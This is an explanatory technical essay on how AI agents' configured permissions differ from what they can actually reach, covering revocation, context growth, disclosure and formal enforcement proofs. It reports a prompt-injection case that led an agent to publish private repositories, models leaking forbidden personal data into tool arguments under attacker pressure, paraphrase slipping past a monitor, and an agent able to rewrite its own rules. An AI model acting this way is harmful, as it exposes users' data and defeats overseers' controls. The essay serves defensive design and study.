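# Static versus dynamic permissions for AI agents: what a configuration allows, what an agent reaches, and whether the gap can be bounded

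## What is configured, what can be reached and what is accessed

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads a request and writes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model reads the result before writing the next action. People use agents to fix code, search company records, answer mail and book travel. These tasks require access to somebody's files, accounts or databases, and whoever sets up the agent must decide beforehand how much access to give it. The principle of least privilege, a long-standing rule in computer security, is that a program should have only the access its job requires. The rule is hard to apply to an agent because much of what the job requires becomes clear only once the agent starts working.

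### Tools, credentials and rules

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists an agent's parts as a language model, a system prompt that defines the agent's purpose, a memory of earlier interactions and user data, and a set of tools. A tool is a capability, such as a database query, a file operation or a call to a web service, together with a description that the model can read. To use a tool, the model emits a tool call, a structured request that contains the tool's name and arguments, and software outside the model executes it. The result becomes part of the model's context, all the text and data available to the model when it chooses its next step.

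Agents now get many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets servers advertise tools and agents call them. MCP tools are designed to be "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them based on the context and the user's prompt. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to deny any call.

Most tools rely on a credential, often a string of characters called a token, which a service accepts as proof that a request comes from someone with rights there. A credential's scope is the set of resources it works on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user who requested the task, the actor that chose the action, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. The service can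 check that the token is valid, but that check does not establish that the user wanted this particular call.

Rules are whatever else the configuration's author specifies, such as which tools may run without asking, which folders are off limits, and whom the agent may email. How they are enforced varies widely. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) sorts permission systems for agents by how each one enforces a user's policy. In some, an AI guardrail judges compliance, and may judge the same call differently on another occasion. In others, an AI model writes enforcement code from the policy in advance. Others have no known enforcement mechanism and rely on the agent's best effort to comply. A rule of this last kind records what its author wants but does not limit what the agent can do.

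### Four sets of operation-resource pairs

To compare what the author wants with what the agent can do, both need the same unit. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, represent a permission as a pair, an operation and a resource. "Read the issues of repository X" is one pair, and "merge a pull request in repository X" is another. Four sets of such pairs describe an agent at work:

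- C, the configured allowance, holds the pairs that the configuration is meant to permit. This is the static permission, which somebody fixes before the run.
- R, the reach, holds every pair the agent could bring about under that configuration, whatever the model chooses to do.
- A, the realised access, holds the pairs the agent has actually exercised so far in a given run.
- T, the task need, holds the pairs that the current task requires.

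C is an intention and R is a fact about the deployment, so nothing guarantees that they match. Parkinson and colleagues use the term "effective authority" for something close to R, the pairs an agent can cause the deployment to perform at a given moment, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. They warn that the component issuing credentials can count only the authority it has issued, while credentials already inside tools, or tokens that tool servers have kept, may let the agent do more. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly distinguishes an AI system's affordances (its technical access) from its permissions (what it may do with that access).

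T is the hardest of the four to define. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that must prepare a report from approved records. It can process those records locally, or it can retrieve a broader dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, even though the task could be done without them. T therefore has to mean what the least intrusive plan needs to do the task well enough. T can have more than one candidate when no single plan is the least intrusive, for example when one needs sensitive local files and another needs to disclose data to a third party.

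A starts empty, and only successful calls add to it. The agent could do everything it has done, so A always lies inside R. If R lies inside C, then A also lies inside C in every run. If some pair p is in R but not in C, then by the definition of R some sequence of model choices brings p about, and in that run A contains a pair outside C. So access stays within the configured allowance in every run exactly when R ⊆ C, that is, when every pair in R is also in C.

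The argument is short, but it replaces a claim about all possible runs, which nobody can try out one by one, with a claim about the deployment, which somebody can at least inspect. Zhou and Zhang state the same condition for an approved policy P:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here M(P) stands for the credentials and enforcement rules that implement the policy, E for the effects those controls allow, and ⟦P⟧ for the effects the policy permits, while α translates the allowed effects into the policy's terms. Claiming this of a real system requires further assumptions, chiefly that no route to a resource bypasses the controls. A clean test run is weak evidence for the claim because, as Zhou and Zhang note, a normal run can leave excessive access unused.

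### Two meanings of "dynamic"

The literature uses "dynamic" in two senses. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) contrasts checking permissions before a task with monitoring them in use. The static version examines the complete set of candidate permissions and removes one of any two that must not occur together, which can remove a permission the task legitimately needed. The runtime version monitors the permissions the agent invokes, in order, so an unused permission triggers nothing. The evaluation covers only the static version, because testing the runtime version requires a live agent acting in a controlled environment.

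More often, "dynamic" describes permissions that change while the agent works. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats access rights as "dynamic states" that last only while the agent maintains certain measures of trust. Access to sensitive systems is available just in time and only for the length of the task. Parkinson and colleagues' proposal, in which an agent leases extra authority and later loses it, is also dynamic in this sense.

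Here, "dynamic permission" means A, the access a run has exercised. Widening or narrowing a permission mid-run changes C, and also changes R if enforcement is updated to match. An agent with a 20-minute lease on write access holds that permission for the full 20 minutes, but the write access becomes part of A only if the agent uses it.

### A broad token and a narrow one

Parkinson and colleagues use a coding assistant as their running example. It connects to GitHub, the code-hosting service, through GitHub's own MCP server, and the user authenticates with a classic personal access token that has the "repo" scope. This gives the agent some 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and they work on any repository the user can access. There may be many such repositories, since a classic token covers all those in the organisations the user can access, plus the user's personal ones, according to GitHub's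 *Managing your personal access tokens*. The user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository. This task requires two read-only tools on that repository, one to list the issues and one to read them.

Suppose the user can access 30 repositories. Forty tools on 30 repositories make about 1,200 tool-repository pairs, of which the task needs 2. A read-only token limited to the one repository leaves the 24 tools that do not write, or about 24 pairs. GitHub (2026) documents two intermediate settings for version 1.4.0 of the server: a read-only mode that drops the write tools, and an option to enable tools by name.

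| Set-up | Tools | Repositories | Pairs | Pairs with a write tool | Pairs beyond the task's 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic token, default tools | 40 | 30 | 1,200 | 480 | 1,198 |
| Classic token, server in read-only mode | 24 | 30 | 720 | 0 | 718 |
| Classic token, only the two issue tools | 2 | 30 | 60 | 0 | 58 |
| Read-only token for one repository | 24 | 1 | 24 | 0 | 22 |
| Read-only token for one repository, only the two issue tools | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

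The figure of 30 and all the products are illustrative, but the pattern does not depend on them. Choosing tools reduces the number of operations but not the number of repositories, while the token's scope can reduce both.

The two rows that pair a classic token with fewer tools also make the set-up look safer than it is, because they count only what the agent can do through the server. The token itself still permits writing. GitHub's instructions suggest keeping it in an environment variable or a small file. An agent that also has a command line and can read that file could call GitHub directly and do anything the token permits, whatever tools the server offers.

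A tool is not a very good unit either. Version 1.4.0 has 41 default tools, including the same 16 that write, and enabling everything roughly doubles the total. Several tools take no repository argument. One of these returns the user's own profile, and a single code search can cover many repositories at once. The tool for reading pull requests combines nine separate read operations. Counts also change between versions. GitHub (2025) announced in October that it had trimmed the default selection and merged its pull request tools into "fewer, more powerful tools". Merging tools this way lowers the count without reducing what an agent can reach. In January GitHub (2026) added automatic filtering of the tool list by the token's permissions. This brings the list closer to what the token allows, but an agent with a narrower, fine-grained token may still see some tools it cannot use.

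### Excess reach and unused allowance

The 1,198 surplus pairs in the table's top row can be either of two problems, depending on what the user meant, and the table cannot show which.

If the user deliberately gave the assistant full access to all 30 repositories, because tomorrow's task may involve a different one, then C and R both contain all 1,200 pairs. Nothing the assistant can do falls outside the configuration, so an auditor who checked whether R ⊆ C would find no violation. The surplus is unused allowance, meaning the pairs in C but not in T. If the user instead wrote in the system prompt that the assistant may only read the issues of one repository, but left the token unchanged, then C contains 2 pairs and matches T exactly, while R still contains 1,200. The surplus is then excess reach, meaning the pairs in R but not in C.

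Closing one gap does not close the other. If a configuration allows more than the task needs, enforcing it perfectly leaves the unused allowance intact. Narrowing the allowance only on paper is in a way worse, because it turns unused allowance into excess reach and gives the person who wrote it a false belief about what the agent can reach. Removing pairs from both gaps takes a decision about what the task needs, followed by a change to the credential or to some other control outside the model.

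An agent can have excess reach even when its policy is written carefully. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one approved summary to Alice, and the written policy correctly records both the content and the recipient. The system then issues a credential that omits these restrictions and grants a generic permission to send mail. The mail service correctly validates the credential, but would also accept it for a message to Bob.

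Configurations can also be too restrictive. If T contains pairs outside C, the task stalls or the agent has to ask for more. If C contains pairs outside R, a control is blocking work that the author meant to allow, which makes the agent less useful but breaches nothing. Much of the unused allowance exists because people want to avoid such stalls. Wu and colleagues observe that granting permissions at installation assumes the resources are known beforehand, whereas an agent's behaviour depends on what its tools and data return at run time. In the GitHub example, the narrow token is enough for summarising issues but not for the next job, fixing a broken build, which requires writing code. A user who foresees this and doesn't want to issue a new token every hour will choose the broad one.

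### Why agents make the gap matter more

Ordinary programs have run with excessive credentials for decades, often without incident. For example, a short script might use the same classic token to fetch one repository's issues every night. The token permits 1,200 pairs, but the script contains calls for only 2 of them and, barring a bug, will never make the others. If an agent replaces the script, the reach rises from 2 to 1,200 with the same token. In either case, a thief who steals the token gets all 1,200. Zhou and Zhang attribute the difference between scripts and agents to how they decide what to do next. Conventional systems have call graphs fixed in code and keep control logic separate from untrusted data, whereas an agent chooses its actions at run time, based on natural-language context that mixes instructions with outside content.

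That mixture makes prompt injection possible. An attacker places instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a bug report, and the model may follow them as if its user had given them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a case that Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs reported in May 2025, in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The attacker needed no credential, because the user's token already covered the private repositories. Parkinson and colleagues say that a token restricted to reading the one public repository would have prevented the attack. Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a way around authorisation, a variant of the old "confused deputy" problem, in which an intermediary uses its authority on behalf of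 someone who has none.

Agents can also access more than a task requires when no attacker is involved. Wu and colleagues describe a travel tool whose description vaguely calls for relevant user data. If the model interprets "relevant" more broadly than the tool requires, the agent collects and shares more data than the booking needs. Agents also choose tools with more privileges than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents did this in more than 30% of cases where a less privileged tool would have worked.

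R counts pairs that no sensible model would ever exercise, so a measure weighted by probability would be better for estimating the likely damage from a given agent. But such a measure depends on which model is running and what content it reads, and either can change after the configuration is written. R depends on neither, so a guarantee about every run has to be based on R.

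## How a tool call turns a permission into context

An agent learns something from a permission only when a tool call uses it and the result enters the agent's context. The agent can then use that result even if the permission is later changed or revoked.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) describes a chief financial officer (CFO) who has an agent answer questions in a company chat channel. The CFO is allowed to see everyone's salary, but some members of the channel are not. Suppose the agent has one tool for looking up payroll records, another for reading budget spreadsheets and a third for posting messages.

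### One call, step by step

The software that runs the agent first places each tool's definition in the model's context. In Model Context Protocol (2025), each definition includes an input schema, which specifies the arguments the tool takes. For the payroll tool, these might be a department and a year. Surapani and colleagues also count the operator, the organisation that deploys the agent, as a party to the call. The operator decides which tools to offer, so this step uses the operator's authority. A log can record which definitions the model received, and Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that applications make the list clear to users.

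The model then emits a call, here the payroll tool's name with the arguments "engineering" and "2026". The call is only a proposal, and the model adds no authority of its own. It can build the arguments from anything in its context, including material unrelated to the tool. Checking the arguments against the schema catches malformed calls and little else. The log needs to record the full arguments because, as *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out, many interfaces show the user only the final response or a short summary of the action.

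Next, an enforcement point outside the model admits or refuses the call. South describes a common arrangement in which one component, such as a gateway, intercepts the request and a separate service decides whether to allow it. That service bases its decision on the operator's policy and on what the finance chief has delegated to the agent. Surapani and colleagues want the decision to rest on two records, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where the content behind the call came from. If an outsider's email contains an instruction to look up salaries and the agent follows it, the call passes the check against the first record because the agent holds the finance chief's authority, but fails the check against the second because the instruction came from an outsider. South recommends logging every authorisation decision.

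If the enforcement point admits the call, the tool runs with a credential. The call can require two authorisations. South notes that MCP's rules govern the link between the agent's software and the tool server, while the server's access to the service behind it often relies on custom code. The payroll database therefore grants access based on the credential the server presents, which might be the finance chief's or a service account's with wider rights. Services often log an agent's call as if the user had made it. An "on-behalf-of" token avoids this by naming both the user who delegated the authority and the agent using it.

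Finally, the server returns the result and the agent's software adds it to the context. The permission check is already over. Unless a filter removes data first, the model can read everything that came back, including rows and fields the task did not need. South's example is a filter that masks personal details before a customer record reaches the model.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on what can be recorded during a run, including instructions, retrieved documents, tool outputs and memory operations. It distinguishes influence from support, since a tool output can sway a decision without justifying it. It also found few reports of traces protected against tampering. A complete log of calls shows what entered the context and when, but not which later outputs depended on that content.

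### What the agent has read only grows

Let Dₙ be everything the agent has read in a session after n calls, and let rₙ be the result of the nth call. Then

Dₙ = Dₙ₋₁ ∪ rₙ

The agent starts with D₀, which contains the system prompt, the user's request and any memories that the software loads. The rule never removes anything from D, so Dₙ contains every earlier D. D also includes details that A, the realised access, does not. A records that the agent has read the payroll database, but not what the queries returned, so a second query adds nothing to A. D includes the results of each query, which could be one salary or ten thousand.

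A context has a maximum length, and software often drops or condenses the oldest messages to make room. This does not always shrink D. In an example from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a system passes only the most recent messages to the model. The user's first message, which states the user's location, has dropped out by the eighth, but the eighth still contains the location because later messages carried it forward. The location would also remain if the first message were deleted on request. It is safest to treat Dₙ as everything that could still affect what the agent does. It resets only when the software discards the context and no stored memory carries the material into a later session.

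### Withdrawing a permission halfway through

Withdrawing a permission removes pairs from C and, once the change is enforced, from R, but it removes nothing from D. Suppose the finance chief asks the agent to post an update on hiring costs in a channel with 12 members, two of whom are allowed to see salaries. After the second call, an administrator withdraws the agent's permission to read payroll records.

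| Call | Request | Permission to read payroll | Outcome | Company data read so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the hiring budget | In force | Admitted | Budget |
| 2 | Read engineering salaries | In force | Admitted | Budget, engineering salaries |
| 3 | Read sales salaries | Withdrawn | Refused | Budget, engineering salaries |
| 4 | Post the update in the channel | Withdrawn | Admitted | Budget, engineering salaries |

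The withdrawal works as intended on the third call. The fourth call needs only the permission to post, which nobody withdrew, so the agent can still post any engineering salary that the second call returned. An administrator who withdrew access because the agent should never have seen salaries would also have to end the session or stop the agent from posting.

Revoking a person's access likewise blocks new reads but does not remove the data they already have. *AuthorityLens* (2026) includes a test in which an agent must remove a user from a private channel. The agent succeeds if the user's new reads fail and the copies the user had already downloaded remain.

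Withdrawal also takes time. Parkinson and colleagues note that the change has to propagate, systems may cache tokens, and requests already under way complete with the old credential. Whatever these late requests return stays in D. South suggests limiting a credential to a set number of operations. A token limited to five payroll queries can't be used for a sixth, however slowly the withdrawal spreads.

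After the withdrawal, A contains a pair that is no longer in C, although every admitted call was permitted when it ran. Comparing A with C therefore only makes sense if each call is checked against the allowance in force when it ran. For a withdrawal to affect later calls of other kinds, the enforcement point must consider what the agent has already read. Parkinson and colleagues propose this. In their worked example, an agent that read private code earlier in the session cannot open a public pull request, even after it has lost permission to read private code.

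### Summaries and stored memory

If the agent summarises the engineering salaries, the summary is a new text with no automatic link to the payroll database. Saving it to memory creates another copy, and software that later deletes the original query result may not find either. *ClawMMU* (2026), a design for agent memory, avoids the search for copies by checking memory when the agent uses it. Every page of memory has a counter that goes up by one whenever the owner revokes or corrects the page, and memory derived from other pages stores the counter values of all its sources. If a stored value is lower than the current one, a source has since been revoked or corrected, and the system treats the derived memory as invalid. The method depends on a correct record of the sources.

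Labeling something as revoked achieves little if retrieval doesn't take the label into account. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five agent-memory systems that keep contradicted facts and label them invalid. Each system held a revoked policy and its replacement, and none enforced the label by default. The revoked policy ranked above its replacement and led agents to take the unsafe action. The study covered revoked facts, not revoked permissions, but a permission system that relied on such labels would fail in the same way.

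### Permission to read and permission to disclose

Material can also leave the context through the arguments of the next tool call. Dong and colleagues tested whether models put personal details into arguments when the prompt forbade it. The models had to draft neutral product-offer text for an invented launch review and return it as a structured call. The prompt contained an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, which the models could read but had been told not to send.

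The experiment had six levels of pressure. At the lowest, the prompt had only empty profile fields. The other levels added a memo that, in the scenario, an attacker had influenced. As the pressure increased, the memo said that the details were required, then that leaving them out was a reason to block the launch. At the highest level, a supposed compliance lead overrode the policy. Dong and colleagues combined the six pressure levels with four policy levels and ran each of the 24 combinations once on each of five models, two from DeepSeek and three from Anthropic's Claude family. A session counted as a violation if any of the four values appeared in the arguments. The table groups their counts by model family.

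| What the prompt told the model | DeepSeek violations (of 12) | Claude violations (of 18) | All (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Use as little personal data as possible | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Do not send these four fields unless authorised | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| The same, tied to purpose and destination, and overriding any memo | 0 | 8 | 8 |

In the 90 sessions where the prompt stated a restriction, the models violated it 40 times, or 44% (95% confidence interval 35% to 55%). Violations in the last column fall from 20 to 8 as the wording gets stricter, with the whole decline coming from the DeepSeek models. The Claude models committed 8 violations with no stated restriction and 8 with the strictest one. Violations were rarely partial, and a violating session copied an average of 3.25 of the four values.

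The models' prose did not reliably indicate what they put in the tool-call arguments. In their 26 violating sessions, the DeepSeek models never used the language of exceptions that Dong and colleagues searched for, so a monitor relying on it would have missed all 26.

The rates deserve little weight because the experiment used one task and one session per combination, and put the policy, memo and personal data in a single prompt. The test software could not recover arguments from 11 responses, 10 of them from Claude Haiku 4.5. These count as free of violations, so the reported rate for that model may be too low. The software also captured the proposed calls locally and sent nothing, so the experiment shows that models write forbidden arguments, but not how often a deployed system would transmit them. Those arguments still show that a restriction in the prompt does not bound R.

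Copying is easy to detect, but a model could also let a person's income shape its output without quoting it. Dong and colleagues tested for this on the two DeepSeek models under a policy that prohibited any use of income. They varied the income among $75,000, $175,000 and $275,000, held everything else fixed, and repeated each condition five times, for 60 calls in all. The field that mattered, the product tier, was "standard" in every call, and no relevant test came close to statistical significance (the smallest p-value was 0.118). Whole outputs differed in 58 of 60 pairs with different incomes, but they also differed in all 120 pairs with the same income, mostly in wording, so these differences are not evidence that income influenced the output.

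This null result could simply mean that the test cannot detect influence. To check, Dong and colleagues ran 30 more calls in which the policy allowed each income to determine a standard, premium or luxury tier. Both models followed the mapping every time. The test can therefore detect influence through the tier field, and it detected none when the policy prohibited that influence. The null result covers only two models, one policy level and a few fields, so it doesn't rule out hidden influence elsewhere.

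The experiment distinguishes two permissions that a list of operation-resource pairs treats as one. In the payroll trace, C contains "read engineering salaries" and "post in the channel", so each call is allowed. The disclosure happens when the agent uses the result of the read as the argument of the post, which no pair describes. Dong and colleagues make authorisation depend on the datum, its origin, the purpose of the call, the destination, and the argument field that would hold the datum. This separates the decision to allow reading a salary for a budget check from the decision to allow sending that salary to a channel.

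Someone has to make those decisions outside the model. Dong and colleagues built a monitor that inspects arguments before a tool runs. In one check on stored sessions, it blocked all 12 prohibited calls, and in another it blocked nine prohibited calls and allowed the three authorised ones. The monitor recognises exact values and transformations registered in advance, such as the mapping from income to tier, so a paraphrase such as "she earns about twice the team average" could get past it.

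### Output that several people can read

Even with a perfect check on the finance chief's authority, the agent could reveal information to people in the chat channel who aren't permitted to see it. OAuth, the standard for many of the tokens agents use, lets software act for one person with some of that person's permissions. The agent answers in the channel on the finance chief's behalf, but everyone there reads the answer. South points out that the agent has no standard way to limit itself to the permissions all the members share.

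A strict rule would send output only to readers who are entitled to everything that informed it. If readers(d) is the set of people who may see item d, then after n calls the permitted readers of any output are

readers(d₁) ∩ readers(d₂) ∩ …, taken over every item in Dₙ.

Including all of Dₙ is cautious, since an answer may use only a little of it. But proving that an item had no influence is hard. For example, testing one attribute of an invented person needed 60 calls. Because D only grows, the set of permitted readers can only shrink. In the payroll trace, the first call leaves all 12 members as permitted readers. The second leaves two, and after that the agent cannot even tell the channel when the next budget meeting is.

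*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) describes a system that works in the other direction, first establishing who is present and then admitting an item to the context only if all of them may see it. The system repeats this check for every model call, so the context can include salaries in the finance chief's private conversation but not when the agent answers in the channel. It labels each remembered item with the people present when the agent recorded it. If Alice, Bob and the agent's owner discuss something together, the agent can recall it later with Bob alone, but it cannot recall for Bob what only Alice and the owner discussed. The label on a summary that draws on both conversations includes only the people who were in both, so it excludes Bob.

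Liu tested the rule on 10,000 synthetic histories of conversations among several people. No forbidden item entered any of 200,000 contexts, whereas retrieval by relevance alone put forbidden items into 82% of its contexts. The design guarantees this result if the system identifies people correctly and checks every route from memory to the model, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as Liu intended. The improvement in recall, the share of relevant facts that appeared among the five items retrieved, is more informative. For facts the audience was entitled to see, recall was 0.30 higher than with retrieval by relevance alone, because forbidden facts no longer took up places among the five.

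That figure doesn't count the useful output the rule prevents, which is its main drawback. The finance chief might be happy to tell the channel the average engineering salary, but an average of restricted records inherits their restriction. In Liu's system, the owner must approve that specific item for that audience, and the approval does not extend to anything derived from it later. Adding a member to a channel can remove items from the agent's context but never add any. If the system cannot establish who is present, the agent may use only public material. These rules require labels on every stored item and a reliable list of readers, which many company chats with guests and shared accounts may not have.

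*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with no experiments, proposes adjusting the answer to the person asking, which would keep more of the useful output. In its example, a senior manager who asks for a summary of a quarterly report gets specific figures and client information, while a junior analyst who makes the same request gets an overview without sensitive figures or client names. Once the system had read the full report, a separate reasoning component would judge what each person should see. Liu objects that redaction at that stage comes too late, because the model has already seen the restricted material. Redaction can still work if the only concern is what people see, but it has to catch everything the restricted material influenced.

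A model can also reveal an item by saying that it is leaving it out. In an example from *Nothing to See Here* (2026), a user asks for a Saturday schedule to share with Sam, adds a family member's fertility appointment, and then asks the model not to mention it. GLM-5.2 keeps the appointment out of the schedule but opens its message to Sam by saying that it will "leave the Maya IVF retrieval out". GPT-5.5 says only that it will leave "that" off the shared schedule, so Sam learns that something is missing but not what. When the user requests the exclusion in the first message, neither model refers to the appointment.

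## Stating the invariant and what a guarantee requires

Rules in a prompt did not stop models from writing forbidden arguments, and more tests would only estimate how often that happens. A guarantee for every run must hold whatever the model writes, so it has to come from the software around the model. For a very small agent, the guarantee and its proof fit on half a page, which shows exactly which facts about the software the proof depends on.

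### A proof for two tools

Suppose an agent has two tools. The call read(f) returns the contents of file f, and send(p, m) sends message m to person p. The configuration's author wants the agent to read files in a folder called "reports" and write to Alice, and to do nothing else:

C = {(read, f) : f is in reports} ∪ {(send, Alice)}

An enforcement point outside the model receives each call c and works out declared(c), the pairs the call is supposed to bring about. For read(f) this is the single pair (read, f), and for send(p, m) it is (send, p). The enforcement point admits c if declared(c) ⊆ C and refuses it otherwise. Let real(c) be the pairs that c actually brings about when it runs, and let Aₙ be the realised access after n calls. Then A₀ = ∅, and

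Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ ∪ real(cₙ₊₁) if the enforcement point admits the call, and Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ if it refuses.

The configuration invariant is the claim that Aₙ ⊆ C for every n in every possible run. The proof is by induction. A₀ is empty, so it lies inside C. Now suppose Aₙ ⊆ C and the model makes another call c. If the enforcement point refuses c, nothing changes. If the enforcement point admits c, then declared(c) ⊆ C. As long as each tool does no more than it declares, real(c) ⊆ declared(c) ⊆ C, so adding real(c) to Aₙ keeps the result inside C.

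This argument shows that R ⊆ C, so the agent has no excess reach, though it may still have unused allowance. The proof does not depend on the model's behavior, so it holds even if the model follows an attacker's instructions at every step.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, prove a version for agents that acquire tools, memories and helper agents as they work. The user fixes a ceiling B when granting authority. The authority active at time t, written Pₜ, may shrink freely and may grow under set conditions, but the monitor always cuts it back to B. For an action a that the monitor admits in state Sₜ,

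Eff(Sₜ, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ Pₜ ⊆ B

Eff corresponds to real and Req to declared, and the extra link lets permissions change during a run while the ceiling stays fixed. A helper agent's authority must lie within its parent's, so every chain of helpers leads back to a ceiling the user issued. Zhang and Zhang also assume that the monitor justifies each action by exactly one grant. Otherwise, a grant to read payroll and another to write to a public folder could together justify copying payroll into the public folder, which neither grant was meant to allow.

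### Removing one condition at a time

The two-tool proof relies on five conditions about the deployment:

1. Every route to a resource passes an enforcement point.
2. The agent cannot write the rules, scopes or credentials that the check relies on.
3. Each tool's declared effects cover its real effects.
4. Tools and credentials join the deployment only through a checked step.
5. The resource that the enforcement point checks is the resource that the tool uses.

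The proof fails if any route can bypass the enforcement points. Suppose the agent's software loads any file whose name the model writes after an @ sign. If the model writes "@payroll.csv", the payroll file enters its context without any tool call, which breaks the proof's assumption that only admitted calls add to A. A more common bypass is an unrestricted command line. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software for running agents. The software is written in Lean 4, a programming language whose compiler also checks mathematical proofs. The paper proves many properties of the software's permission checks but excludes a shell without a sandbox from the confinement argument.

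An agent may be able to change the rules that constrain it. Suppose administrators change the list of approved recipients by mailing a command to Alice's address, where a script picks it up. The agent may write to Alice, so it can mail a command that approves Bob, and its next message to Bob passes the check. Both calls satisfy the rule in force when they are made, but that rule no longer matches C. L3M keeps each agent's grant, the record of its authority, where the agent cannot write to it, and its file tools refuse any path into the directory that holds the working copy. However, an agent with the "wild" permission has an unsandboxed shell and could change the grant with one command. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that a review prompt is the only safeguard against this.

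Many chat services fetch a preview of any web address in a message. If Alice's service does, send(Alice, m) also makes a request to a stranger's server whenever m contains a link, and that link can contain a figure from a report. The declaration lists only (send, Alice), so real(c) is no longer inside declared(c). A correct declaration can also become false later because, as Zhang and Zhang point out, an unchanged wrapper may call a remote service whose implementation has changed.

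In another constructed case, a new tool becomes available without being checked. A coding agent may read a repository, edit its source and run tests, but it has no network tool. Partway through the session, the agent's software reloads its configuration and adds a network service without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs the tests with their output directed to the new server. The monitor admits the call because "run tests" is permitted, and data leaves the machine. The monitor has applied its rule correctly, but to outdated information about the deployment. Repeating the call k times produces k forbidden transmissions, so the damage has no limit. A credential can also become available without being checked. If a file in the reports folder contains a password, any tool that accepts a password as an argument can reach whatever that password opens.

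Finally, a name that passes the check may still lead to something the agent isn't permitted to reach. The path reports/q3.txt is inside the permitted folder, but the file there could be a symbolic link, which the operating system follows to payroll.csv. L3M's proof that file tools cannot name a path outside the agent's folders covers only the text of the path, and separate code resolves the path at run time and refuses symbolic links. The target can also change between the check and the use. Agent libOS, an operating-system layer for agents (Zhang, 2026), converts file paths and repository names to a standard form before checking them. Just before carrying out the operation, it repeats any check that depends on state that can change.

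### Permission and authority

The chat preview and the mail script both let an agent cause something it could not do directly. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission from authority, two ideas that the word "access" blurs. A program's permissions are the actions it may perform on objects it can access directly. Its authority is every effect it may cause, directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. If one program may read a password file and sends copies to a second program that may not, the second has authority to read the file but not permission. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) addresses the broader problem that separately written programs meant to cooperate may instead interfere destructively with each other.

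Permission without authority is possible too. *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (Koepe, 2019) gives a small program in which object b has a reference to a counter and a method that increases it. Object d has a reference only to b, but it can raise the counter by calling b's method, so it has authority over the counter without permission. Object c has a reference to the counter, but its method does nothing, so it has permission without authority. The nightly script with the broad GitHub token also had permission without authority for every pair that its code never used.

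This affects what "least privilege" should mean. Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether the principle requires the least permission or the least authority, and they consider the difference enormous. Taking away an agent's payroll credential reduces its permissions, but its authority stays the same if a tool server will still fetch payroll records for it.

Permission and authority each have a current and an eventual form. Whether a program has permission now depends only on the present arrangement of access rights. Whether it will eventually have permission also depends on how every program that might pass rights along behaves. Miller and Shapiro say that nobody can predict this in general, but a conservative bound can give a reliable "no" or a "maybe". An arrangement-only bound assumes that every program will do the worst its rights permit. A partially behavioural bound is tighter because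 it takes into account what some of the programs actually do. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, defined these bounds formally. In Koepe's presentation of their work, a program's eventual authority lies inside the authority that any correct description of its behaviour allows, which in turn lies inside the authority it would have if it could do anything at all:

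eventual authority ⊆ behavioural authority ⊆ maximal authority

A usable bound on an agent's reach must assume the worst of the model, because nobody can specify its behaviour, but rely on the tools and the enforcement point, whose code people can read. Assuming the worst of everything would mean crediting the agent with all the rights of every server it can contact. Miller and Shapiro argue that security theorists made this mistake for thirty years. By treating all programs as hostile, the theorists ignored the programs that enforce security and "proved" that some workable policies were impossible.

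How a tool names its resources also changes how much authority it needs. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" passes two names to the copying program, which must be able to open any file the user might name. The command "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt" has the same effect, but the user's shell opens both files and passes them to cat already open. Cat could do its job with access to those two files alone, although ordinary systems still run it with all the user's authority. An agent tool that takes a path from the model is like cp, so its safety depends on the check of the path. A tool that receives an open file cannot be tricked into opening another, because the file it uses is the same object that passed the check. However, something other than the tool must choose the file.

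### Deciding whether a right can leak

The two-tool agent's permissions never change. But many real deployments let agents create helpers, share credentials and install tools, so someone must work out who could eventually hold which permissions.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, gave this question its standard form. They describe a system by a matrix with a row for each subject (such as a running program) and a column for each object (such as a file), and each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Commands change the matrix by adding or deleting rights or by creating or destroying subjects and objects, sometimes after first testing for certain rights. For example, one command lets the owner of a file give another subject the right to read it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that did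 not have it.

No algorithm can answer this question for every system. General sets of commands can imitate a computer, with the matrix as its memory and each command as a step of its program. One can arrange the commands so that the right leaks exactly when the program reaches a certain state, and no algorithm can predict that for all programs.

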